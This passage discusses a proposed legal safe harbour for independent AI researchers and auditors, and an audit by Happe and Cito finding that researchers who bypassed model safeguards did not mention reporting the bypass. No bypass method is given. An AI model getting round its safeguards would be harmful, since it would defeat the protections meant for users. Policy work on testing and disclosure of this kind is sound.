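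Brundage and colleagues similarly propose a safe harbour that would protect good-faith testing by independent researchers and auditors from lawsuits and account suspensions. Researchers would have to follow responsible disclosure practices and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information, and a court could decide afterwards whether they had. Developers could write most of this protection into their own terms before any law required it. Auditors need protection because a company could sue over an unfavourable report, and an auditor with far less money might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. But Brundage and colleagues warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable for harm.

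Legal protection alone may not persuade researchers to report what they find. In three of the papers that Happe and Cito audited, researchers had contacted a developer about dangerous capabilities, but none of those who bypassed safeguards mentioned reporting the bypass. A safe harbour would help if they feared punishment, but not if they saw no benefit in reporting or did not think of a bypass as a flaw, and the audit cannot show which of these reasons applied.
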